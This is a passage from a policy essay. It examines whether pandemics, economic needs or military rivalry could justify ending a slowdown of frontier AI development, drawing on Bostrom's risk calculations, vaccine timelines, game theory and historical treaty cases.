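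Bostrom's earlier work shows how much this omission matters. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in our galactic supercluster and calculated that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on conservative assumptions. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose very few of these lives compared with extinction. For a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, he wrote, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

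At that rate, avoiding even the break-even risk of 0.018 percent would justify a delay of about 180,000 years. For someone who cares only about the long future, a pandemic that killed millions but left civilisation intact would hardly ever justify adding to the risk from AI. The exception is an emergency that could itself end civilisation. If an engineered pathogen had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and newer AI would halve that chance, that person should accept up to half a percentage point of added risk from AI.

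The 2003 essay also anticipated the 2026 paper. In it, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of people dying of old age before advanced technology could save them. This view would favour speed more than a view that counts everyone who might ever live. The two works do not contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions about who counts. Replying to other readers of the 2026 paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he was examining one component of a more complex ethics. That reasonably defends the philosophy, but a politician who wants a restart could still quote the 97 percent without the qualification.

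Häggström also complains that the model measures people's well-being but takes little account of what they want. He expects that an ordinary person would think it mad to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He correctly mentions that an immediate launch is sometimes the model's best choice at a 95 percent risk, but this happens when future years are not discounted and waiting brings no safety progress. If safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year, the best choice from the same starting risk would be to wait 15.5 years.

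Bostrom considers some wishes beyond self-interest. An old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of a parent. He thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out, but they concern only people alive today. No opposing wish offsets the wish that humanity should continue or that one's great-grandchildren should exist.

A footnote in the paper allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die, and an online critic pointed out an awkward consequence. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch would be worthwhile by the simple formula. Hardly anyone would agree, because adding up years of life leaves out something most people care about, such as a right not to be killed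 for the benefit of others.

Consent also matters. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whose lives a launch would risk. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a complete ban, and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. An emergency makes consent harder to obtain, since a government in a hurry has no time for a world vote and frightened people may agree to things they do not understand. Consent would be easier to defend if people gave it in advance, to a rule that names the emergencies in which a restart is allowed.

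Another weakness in the case for an emergency restart is that it depends on medical benefits arriving quickly, much more than Bostrom's case does. His model lowers everyone's mortality the moment a launch succeeds, although he expects clinical trials to slow medical breakthroughs from AI that falls short of superintelligence. If the benefits took five years to arrive, the 97 percent threshold in his simple model would fall only to 96.8 percent, because five years is short compared with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In a two-year pandemic, the same delay would mean that the benefits arrived after the pandemic had ended.

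Doubt about whether rejuvenation will work at all matters more. Even so, if a successful launch had a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the threshold would still be 77 percent. The small chance of a very long life accounts for most of the average, so the threshold stays high unless rejuvenation is extremely unlikely or people give distant years less weight. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the method, though it is ordinary expected-value reasoning.

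Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. His advice, so far as he gives any, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before launch, when researchers can examine the real system. He thinks a badly designed pause could do more harm than no pause. His paper gives some support to a government that wants to end an early, open-ended halt, but it also supports a short pause just before launch, even in most of the cases with doubled mortality.

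### Growth against extinction

Many of the needs that could end a slowdown are economic rather than medical. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford University economist Charles Jones, models the trade-off between economic growth and extinction risk. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. A second car, for example, improves life less than the first. If that value falls quickly, even very rapid growth cannot make up for a modest risk of death.

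A one-step version shows how large the effect is. Suppose that AI permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by *G*, and that a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times a year's consumption. Economists describe how fast consumption loses value with a number γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before. Taking a year's consumption as the unit, a year of life is worth 6 today and

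6 + (*G*¹⁻ᵞ − 1)/(1 − γ)

after the increase, or 6 + ln *G* when γ is 1. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 minus the ratio of the old value to the new.

| How fast consumption loses value | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 10% | 28% | 100% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 6% | 8% | 8% |

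Two people could agree on how much growth AI would bring and how dangerous it is, yet reach opposite conclusions because one uses γ = 1 and the other γ = 3. The choice of γ matters little if AI doubles consumption, but it matters enormously if AI brings the explosive growth that some enthusiasts expect. Estimates of how much AI adds to productivity therefore cannot settle the question alone.

The percentages in the table are high because the gains are permanent. If a recession cut everyone's consumption by 5 percent for two years, each person would lose a tenth of one year's consumption. The average person's remaining 40 years of life are worth 240 years' consumption, so preventing the entire recession would justify an added extinction risk of about 0.04 percent, and preventing a tenth of it about 0.004 percent. The loss would matter more to people who were already poor, but preventing a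 temporary slump is still a far weaker reason to accept the risk than a lasting rise in income.

Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because each is another year to enjoy what one has. Bostrom cites earlier work by Robert Hall and Jones, who used the same idea to explain why societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. In a rich country, then, the prospect of better medicine can justify a riskier restart than the prospect of growth can, if the medicine would actually arrive.

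## A pandemic and the demand for new drugs and vaccines

Whether newer AI could deliver a new vaccine or drug in time to help in a pandemic depends on which steps slow development and whether AI can speed them up.

### From a virus to a vaccine

Developers first choose a target. For a vaccine this is usually an antigen, a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to attack. For a drug it is usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. They design the vaccine or molecule and test it in the laboratory and in animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, and phase 2 tests dose and effect in a larger group. Phase 3 compares the product with a placebo or an existing treatment, and for a vaccine it often involves tens of thousands of people. A regulator reviews the results, factories produce doses in bulk and health workers deliver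 them.

Developing a vaccine normally takes several years and can cost up to $500 million, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Work on a Covid-19 vaccine moved much faster. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein. Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February (Moderna, 2020).

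| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | 13 January | 2 |
| First trial batch finished | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March | 65 |
| Phase 3 trial began | 27 July | 198 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |

Design took two days, while human trials and their review took 277 days. Design was that fast because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to use. Designing a vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family could take much longer, and decades of research have still not produced an HIV vaccine.

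Moderna's development plan (2020) listed the evidence the company needed before starting phase 3, a large trial. Animals had to produce antibodies that blocked the virus, resist deliberate infection and show no sign that vaccination made the disease worse. Moderna also needed safety and immune data from volunteers who had received their second dose. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, saved time by letting trial phases overlap with one another and with animal studies, according to GAO's official audit, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Shortages caused delays that offset some of the time saved. One vaccine plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers had normally shipped within a week, FDAnews reported.

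### The 100-day plan and an outbreak that tested it

Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus, and millions of people died in the meantime. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, then planned to cut this time to 100 days, and the G7 countries endorsed the plan. This 100 Days Mission now also covers tests and treatments, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). According to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, CEPI calculated that the theoretical minimum under current practices was 250 days. In *From pandemic to preparedness*, Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, points out that the 100 days begin only once someone has detected and characterised the threat.

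On Moderna's timeline, AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Even if it had somehow eliminated all the time before the first volunteer was dosed, it would have saved 65 days, with another 277 remaining.

An epidemic tested the plan in 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. It had no approved vaccine. A team at Oxford took a candidate from concept to clinical trial in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, before anyone had been vaccinated in the first safety trial of 50 adults (Reuters, *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, 2026). Researchers injected the first volunteers 80 days after the first reported case,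 less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that a hundred days after the emergency declaration, there was still no approved vaccine and the outbreak was far from under control. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial only on 30 November, nearly 200 days after the declaration. By then Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). It had confirmed little more than 2,500 cases at the time of the first injection. Hundreds of thousands of doses had been in storage for months, and nobody knew whether they worked.

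Some of the delay had non-scientific causes. Lurie and Kelland, both of CEPI, say that the vaccine programme needed another $128 million to keep its late-stage trials on schedule. Elizabeth Higgs, former associate director of the US National Institutes of Health division that helped run vaccine trials during the West African epidemic, told NPR that the division no longer exists (WXXI News, *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain*, 2026). According to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*, scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007 but gave priority to the more common Ebola virus. With funding, they could have developed a vaccine years earlier.

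### What AI has delivered by late 2026

The most advanced drug from generative AI is probably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. One of the company's AI systems identified the target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis, and another generated the molecule. A phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The results are encouraging, but each group was small and the trial was short.

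Phase 3 began in September 2026 and aims to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, expects final approval three to four years after phase 3 began, under favourable conditions (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI may have found this drug unusually quickly, but even under those conditions patients will wait for it until about 2030.

Vaccine design is at an earlier stage. Researchers at Cambridge gave an AI system the genetic codes of many coronaviruses and had it design one antigen meant to protect against the whole family. They tested the vaccine's safety in 39 people and found a "modest" effect on the immune system, according to *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. A study of about 200 people comes next. Protein-design models can also propose antibodies, but a developer must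 still produce them and test them in animals and people.

The contributions of general models have been more disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had led the discovery of an enzyme system that might offer a new way to edit genes. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a group of 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 such enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

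Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. He had regularly used Claude in that work and shared key findings with it, and he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said it knew of no earlier publication about the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. Even on Anthropic's account, nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The agents sped up the search for something worth studying, but developing a treatment would take much more work.

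Less glamorous uses of AI may matter more in an emergency. According to Anthropic's own announcement, summarised in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025), the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that epidemiologists responding to the outbreak used AI to compare it with earlier ones and to map cases against areas of armed conflict, where contact tracers might be in danger.

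Almost none of this work would have needed an exemption from a slowdown. Insilico and the Cambridge team used specialised systems. The general models that searched the DNA database and wrote the trial documents already exist, so a limit on new models would leave them in use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more likely to interfere with such work, because it prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than that to train. A cap aimed at general models could therefore also block the largest biological ones, which would be very harmful in a pandemic. Drafters could correct this without allowing any new general model.

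### How a severe pandemic could break a slowdown

A future virus could spread like Covid, kill ten times as many of the people it infects, and belong to a family that vaccine designers know little about. Existing specialised models would have too little data on it to be much use. If an American company had withheld a finished general model from release, and its scientists believed the model could find a target for a drug or vaccine, very few presidents would leave it unused.

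A general model could also help at every stage at once, by looking for existing drugs that might work against the virus, planning trials, rescheduling factories and drafting applications to regulators. Its help with each task might save only a few days, but a few days could save many lives. Covid vaccines saved more than 14 million lives in their first year, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, or about 38,000 a day on average. If each day gained in starting the rollout saved that many, starting ten days earlier would save 380,000. By the earlier break-even calculation, that would justify an added extinction risk of about 0.005 percent.

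Better designs could also raise the odds of success. About 30 percent of drugs and vaccines fail in phase 1, according to *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*. Of those that remain, 69 percent fail in phase 2, another 42 percent of the rest fail in phase 3, and regulators reject 15 percent of those that pass. Overall, about 11 candidates in 100 succeed. If better design halved the failure rate in phase 2, about 23 in 100 would succeed. With ten candidates that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works would rise from 68 to 92 percent. Real candidates often share a target and fail together, so the gain could be smaller, but for a difficult virus it might determine whether the world gets a vaccine.

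Politics would also favour a restart. Americans are more hopeful about AI in medical research than about any other use of it. In 2020, governments gambled on several vaccines at once and waived rules that got in the way, as the European Union did with its rules on genetic modification. In another pandemic, a frightened government might see restarting frontier AI development as a small additional risk.

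### Why trials take months

Even a well-designed vaccine has to be tested to find out whether it protects people. Researchers vaccinate one group, give another a placebo, and wait for enough people to fall ill. Suppose that 15,000 people receive the placebo and 0.3 percent of them fall ill each month. That is 45 cases a month, so if the trial needs 90 cases in this group, researchers must wait two months after participants have had time to develop immunity. Recruiting twice as many people would halve that wait. Researchers could detect the benefit of a more effective vaccine after fewer cases, but they would still have to wait for those cases to occur.

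Testing for safety also takes time. If none of *n* vaccinated people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A trial that vaccinates 50 people therefore cannot rule out a serious reaction in 6 percent of recipients. With 15,000 vaccinated people, the limit falls to 1 in 5,000. Adding participants does not shorten the wait for late reactions. For Covid vaccines, the US Food and Drug Administration wanted half the participants followed for at least two months after their last dose. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, so the two waits add up to about 88 days, which would leave 12 of the 100 days for everything else.

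Regulators could accept less evidence. They could approve a vaccine because a few hundred volunteers developed the right antibodies, or let researchers test it by deliberately infecting volunteers. Either choice could save more time than designing the vaccine faster, and neither requires a frontier model.

Manufacturing and delivery would limit the benefit further. The Bundibugyo doses were ready early because the Oxford vaccine used the same technology as the university's Covid vaccine, and the Serum Institute already had the factory to make it. Making billions of doses of an unfamiliar product would be harder. Lurie and Kelland doubt that disease surveillance and contact tracing in Congo are strong enough to support an effective rollout of any vaccine.

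### Laboratories and trials run by AI agents

Most of these objections assume that AI gives advice and people do the work. Agents that operated laboratory robots could run experiments day and night. Melanie Saville, then CEPI's head of research, saw uses for AI ranging from identifying antigens to automating clinical trials, according to Citeline's *How AI Can Help Reduce Vaccine R&D*. Agents could recruit volunteers, check data as it came in and prepare the next phase before the current one ended. Such automation is still mostly a research topic. Anthropic's new biology laboratory is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with minimal human involvement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

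If agents had halved the 65 days before Moderna dosed its first volunteer, cut the next 133 days (up to the start of phase 3) to 60, and cut the last 144 to 100, the vaccine would have been authorised after about 190 days instead of 342. These reductions are guesses, and the total is still far above the 100-day target. But at the average rate above, authorisation five months earlier would have saved millions of lives. The slowness of trials therefore weakens the argument for a restart but doesn't refute it.

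The larger difficulty is that AI agents would need robots, trial sites and agreements with regulators. These take years to put in place, and training a better model in the middle of a pandemic would not provide them. If they were already in place, existing agents might do much of the work. Restarting frontier development would then add only the difference in ability between those agents and newer ones, though that difference could be large after a long halt.

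AI might one day predict human responses well enough to replace part of a trial. Andy Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group, thinks AI tools could eventually predict how the immune system will respond, though he says human trials are the real test. Regulators would want to compare years of AI predictions with trial results before relying on the predictions. This work is most useful if done before a pandemic, as is designing and testing vaccines for each family of viruses. But political pressure to end the slowdown would be greatest once a pandemic had begun, when much of the opportunity to prepare had passed.

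### An outbreak that AI helped cause

Some of the knowledge used to design vaccines can also help someone design a dangerous virus. Akwagyiram praises the use of AI against Ebola but acknowledges this worry, and Lucera's interview covers the same danger in AI-accelerated vaccine design.

If investigators found that a terrorist group had used an AI model to make a virus more contagious, people would want drugs and vaccines as urgently as in a natural pandemic, but they would also fear that more powerful AI would lead to more such viruses. Governments would probably tighten the limits on AI. They might restrict models already in use, extend the rules to specialised biological models and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check every order. Laboratory accidents had a similar effect in 2014, when the United States paused funding for some risky virus research. The case for ending the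 slowdown would also be weaker on its merits, because doing so would increase the risk of another engineered pandemic as well as the risk of losing control over AI.

Some people would surely argue that defenders need better AI than attackers have. This argument would have some force if the attackers had used a model that anyone could download, because no new limit could recall it. But the argument supports giving stronger tools to vetted vaccine developers, which does not require letting every company train larger general models.

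A pandemic's effect on the slowdown would depend largely on where people believed the virus came from. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid. If the origin of a new virus were equally uncertain, governments could blame nature or AI, depending on whether they wanted to restart AI development or limit it more strictly.

### How likely such a pandemic is

A pandemic as devastating as Covid has a 27.5 percent chance of occurring within ten years, according to a risk model cited in *Pandemic preparedness and response*. If effective vaccines reached people within 100 days of a new pathogen's discovery, the chance would fall to 8.1 percent. Assuming the risk is the same each year, these figures equal annual chances of about 3.2 and 0.8 percent.

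| Length of slowdown | Chance of a Covid-scale pandemic | Chance if vaccines take 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 2% |
| 5 years | 15% | 4% |
| 20 years | 47% | 16% |

Estimates like these rest on few past pandemics, and climate, travel and laboratory practice could all change the odds. Still, they suggest that a short pause would probably end before the next pandemic like Covid, and that one has roughly an even chance of occurring during a twenty-year halt. Supporters of a long halt therefore have a strong reason to pay for faster vaccine development. Governments seem to be neglecting this. Global readiness is becoming more fragile, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

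### Would the need be credible, shared and lasting?

The need for more advanced AI is barely credible if the virus is of a familiar kind. Researchers can already design a vaccine within days, AI permitted under the slowdown can do much of the paperwork, and people would still have to wait for trial results. The need is more credible if the virus is unfamiliar, if a finished model is awaiting release, or if AI agents can already run laboratories. It is also somewhat more credible for drugs than for vaccines, because a model might find an existing medicine that doctors already know to be safe, although they would still need a trial to learn whether it worked against the new disease.

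A pandemic on the scale of Covid would be more widely shared than almost any other emergency. Covid reached nearly every country within months, so the American and Chinese governments would both have felt the need for new drugs and vaccines. Fewer countries share that need in a regional epidemic. The Oxford vaccine against Bundibugyo entered its efficacy trial in Congo on the same day that Amodei published his second essay calling for slower AI. Nearly 6,000 people had died of the virus, but few of the people who decide how fast frontier AI advances live near the outbreak. Even in a global pandemic, governments might prefer a national advantage to a joint restart, just as many competed for the first Covid vaccines.

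The need would also last. The World Health Organization's international emergency for Covid lasted more than three years, from 30 January 2020 to 5 May 2023. A company with a finished model could easily help within that time. But if a government lifted the limit after three months, and a developer then spent six months training a model that immediately designed a vaccine, at Moderna's pace the vaccine would be authorised after about 20 months, compared with less than 11 for the first Covid vaccines. The new model might still help with later variants or treatments, but it would come too late for the deadliest part of the wait for a vaccine.

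A severe pandemic is more likely to bring about the end of a slowdown than to be a good reason for ending it. The pressure to end it would be strongest in the first months, when deaths were rising, no vaccine had been shown to work, and officials knew least about what was delaying one.

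## War and the fear of falling behind a rival

Governments could in principle agree to restart AI development together during a pandemic, because a vaccine developed in one country can save lives in another. Military advantage, however, is relative to a rival. If two hostile states both acquire better AI for finding targets or breaking into networks, neither is safer from the other, and both face whatever risk the restart added.

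Military fears can create three separate needs. A war under way creates demand for anything that helps the armed forces within weeks or months. A crisis that makes war likely, such as a blockade of Taiwan, creates demand for preparation while there is still time. Standing rivalry can create a need without an emergency if a government fears that another state will grow much stronger during the slowdown. Like cancer, that fear exists before any slowdown begins, so it is a new reason to end one only if the rival turns out to be closer than the drafters believed.

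Some wars create hardly any need for newer AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and the conflict was still restricting energy shipments in October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. OpenAI paused frontier training during those months anyway. Iran builds no frontier models, so the pause gave it no lead, but pausing during a war with China could let China get ahead.

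### How one restart creates the need for another

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to keep a limit on AI or restart. A state that restarts alone gains 4 points from its lead, and the other loses 6 by falling behind. Each restart also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, which takes 2 points from each state. The numbers are invented. The table gives A's result first.

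| | B keeps the limit | B restarts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A restarts** | 2, −8 | −4, −4 |

A does better by restarting whether B keeps the limit (2 instead of 0) or restarts too (−4 instead of −8). B reasons the same way, so both restart and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's restart also increases B's need to restart, because it doubles what B gains by doing so, from 2 points to 4.

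The result changes if governments take the danger more seriously. Let each restart cost both states 5 points instead of 2. Restarting alone now yields −1, which is worse than 0. But if B restarts, A gets −10 by following and −11 by staying put. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, and the decision depends on trust. If a lead is worth *g*, falling behind costs *b*, and the danger from each restart costs *r* (somewhere between *g* and *b*), a state does better by restarting once it thinks the chance that its rival will restart is above

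(*r* − *g*)/(*b* − *g*).

With these numbers the threshold is 50 percent. A crisis raises *b*, because the rival might soon use its lead in a war. If *b* rises from 6 to 14, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and a mild suspicion is enough for a state to abandon the limit. If *r* is higher than *b*, a state keeps the limit whatever its rival does. Disagreements about how dangerous AI is therefore matter as much as disagreements about the rival.

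Verification means checking that the other state obeys the limit, for example through inspections or chip tracking. It reduces how long a cheating state can stay ahead. In the table's example, if inspectors discover a secret restart early enough, the other state can follow when the lead has had only a quarter of its full effect. The cheating state then gains 1 point instead of 4, suffers the danger of two restarts, and ends with −3 instead of 2. It no longer benefits from cheating, even though neither government has become friendlier or more worried about AI. The state that trusted its rival ends with −5.5 instead of −8.

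This works only if the cheated state can restart quickly. A treaty that dismantled both sides' chips and research teams would make it harder to start cheating, but also harder to respond to it. Governments are most likely to expel foreign inspectors during a crisis, so verification could fail just as *b* was rising.

### What Trump, Beijing and Amodei want

President Trump treats AI as a contest with one winner. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that when American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He values the lead highly and apparently gives little weight to the danger, as in the first version of the table.

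Beijing dismissed the same calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, added that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve no one's interests. China has some reason to be suspicious. TechRadar reports that Amodei, in the same essay that called for slowing down, warned that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead. If both countries slow down equally, the United States stays ahead, so a Chinese official could see the top left cell of the table as a promise to remain second, even though it may be 0, 0 to an American.

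Amodei takes the danger far more seriously than Trump does, but he will not accept an authoritarian state taking the lead. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he writes that he believes in "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". On this view, a democracy may slow AI development only as far as its lead over authoritarian rivals allows.

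### How large the American lead is

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. The first figure is based mainly on work by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared public release dates and found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

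The second figure is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculated that the top American developers have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese developers. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch observed, which mildly supports both estimates.

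Both figures are uncertain. There is little evidence on distillation, and release dates probably understate the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months. The article adds two months for this, as a personal estimate. It also suggests that China gains more than 6.5 months in all, since companies slightly behind can buy last year's training data cheaply, read about techniques that work, or steal secrets.

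Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if four doublings account for 13 months, each accounts for a little over three. American developers who gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead rather than half of it. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might not shrink it at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait just as long for new models to copy.

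This is a good answer to the claim that any American slowdown gives China the lead, but it does not cover a pause, which is neither of the article's two scenarios. During a pause, Chinese companies could keep copying finished American models until they caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take perhaps six months. With no newer American models to copy, they would probably then slow down, but they would be in front. A slowdown that preserves the American lead also gives China little reason to join, although Washington could easily adopt it alone.

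### Whether a coalition could hold a limit

MIRI's answer to the fear of being overtaken is that a coalition can enforce a limit if it controls the chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three Korean and American companies supply most of the memory. China is trying to reproduce each of these steps, but its progress is slow. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, hardly any country outside the coalition could make modern AI chips, and the chips those countries already had would gradually wear out.

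Coalition members would also forbid their citizens to help a banned project abroad. If a state pressed ahead anyway, the coalition would begin with sanctions and could go on to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. MIRI concedes that a unilateral halt by the leading country would most likely fail, and that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop a rival from rushing to build superintelligence.

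The argument is persuasive for small and medium-sized countries but much less so for the United States and China, because the plan needs both of them as enforcers. If they went to war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, the coalition's two most important members would be fighting each other. Bombing a rogue data centre would also be riskier if its owner had nuclear weapons.

### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1950

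The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. American scientists had given low priority to studying the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, now wanted an all-out effort to build it.

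The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six thought nobody should ever build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. They argued that Americans could probably detect a foreign test with existing instruments, and that the atomic bombs already in stock were enough for retaliation.

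The commissioners sided with the scientists by three votes to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the bomb and it did not. Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to an aide's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said there was then no choice. He announced his decision to go ahead that day, four months after the news of the Soviet test.

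Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. The design that American scientists had been studying turned out to be unworkable, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one only in 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one with a two-stage design comparable to the American one.

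Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and he was probably right to conclude that it could. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have gone ahead even if the United States had held back, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. But the weapons physicist Herbert York argued in 1976 that the United States could safely have waited, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up soon after a Soviet test. The two claims are compatible, but if York is right, Truman overestimated the danger of being second for a year or two.

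York's advice to wait and see is harder to follow with AI, because a finished model can stay inside a data centre, whereas a nuclear test leaves traces in the air that other countries can collect. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead could also grow while the other side is still trying to find out whether there is one. Waiting therefore requires inspections that would catch a restart before it produces a model.

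### The landmine treaty withdrawals of 2025

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined it, but Russia did not. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland said it also intended to leave. All five parliaments agreed by large majorities, in Finland by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

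The five countries were at peace but preparing for a possible war, having watched Russia use mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine could not lawfully complete a withdrawal while it was fighting, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so leaving allowed it to rearm but did not restore its stockpile.

Nine months passed between the ministers' recommendation and the first withdrawals, and nearly everything happened in public. The governments also acted as a group, so none had to break a humanitarian norm alone. A group of American allies could leave an AI treaty in the same way. But fear of Russia did not lead all of its neighbours to withdraw. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and criticised the others for leaving.

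The comparison with AI is limited because a minefield can maim people nearby for decades but cannot escape and threaten humanity. In the table's terms, *r* was low, and the governments that left believed mines would help them whatever Russia did next. They also had no hope of mutual restraint, since Russia had never accepted the ban. An AI treaty that included China would start from a better position.

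### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

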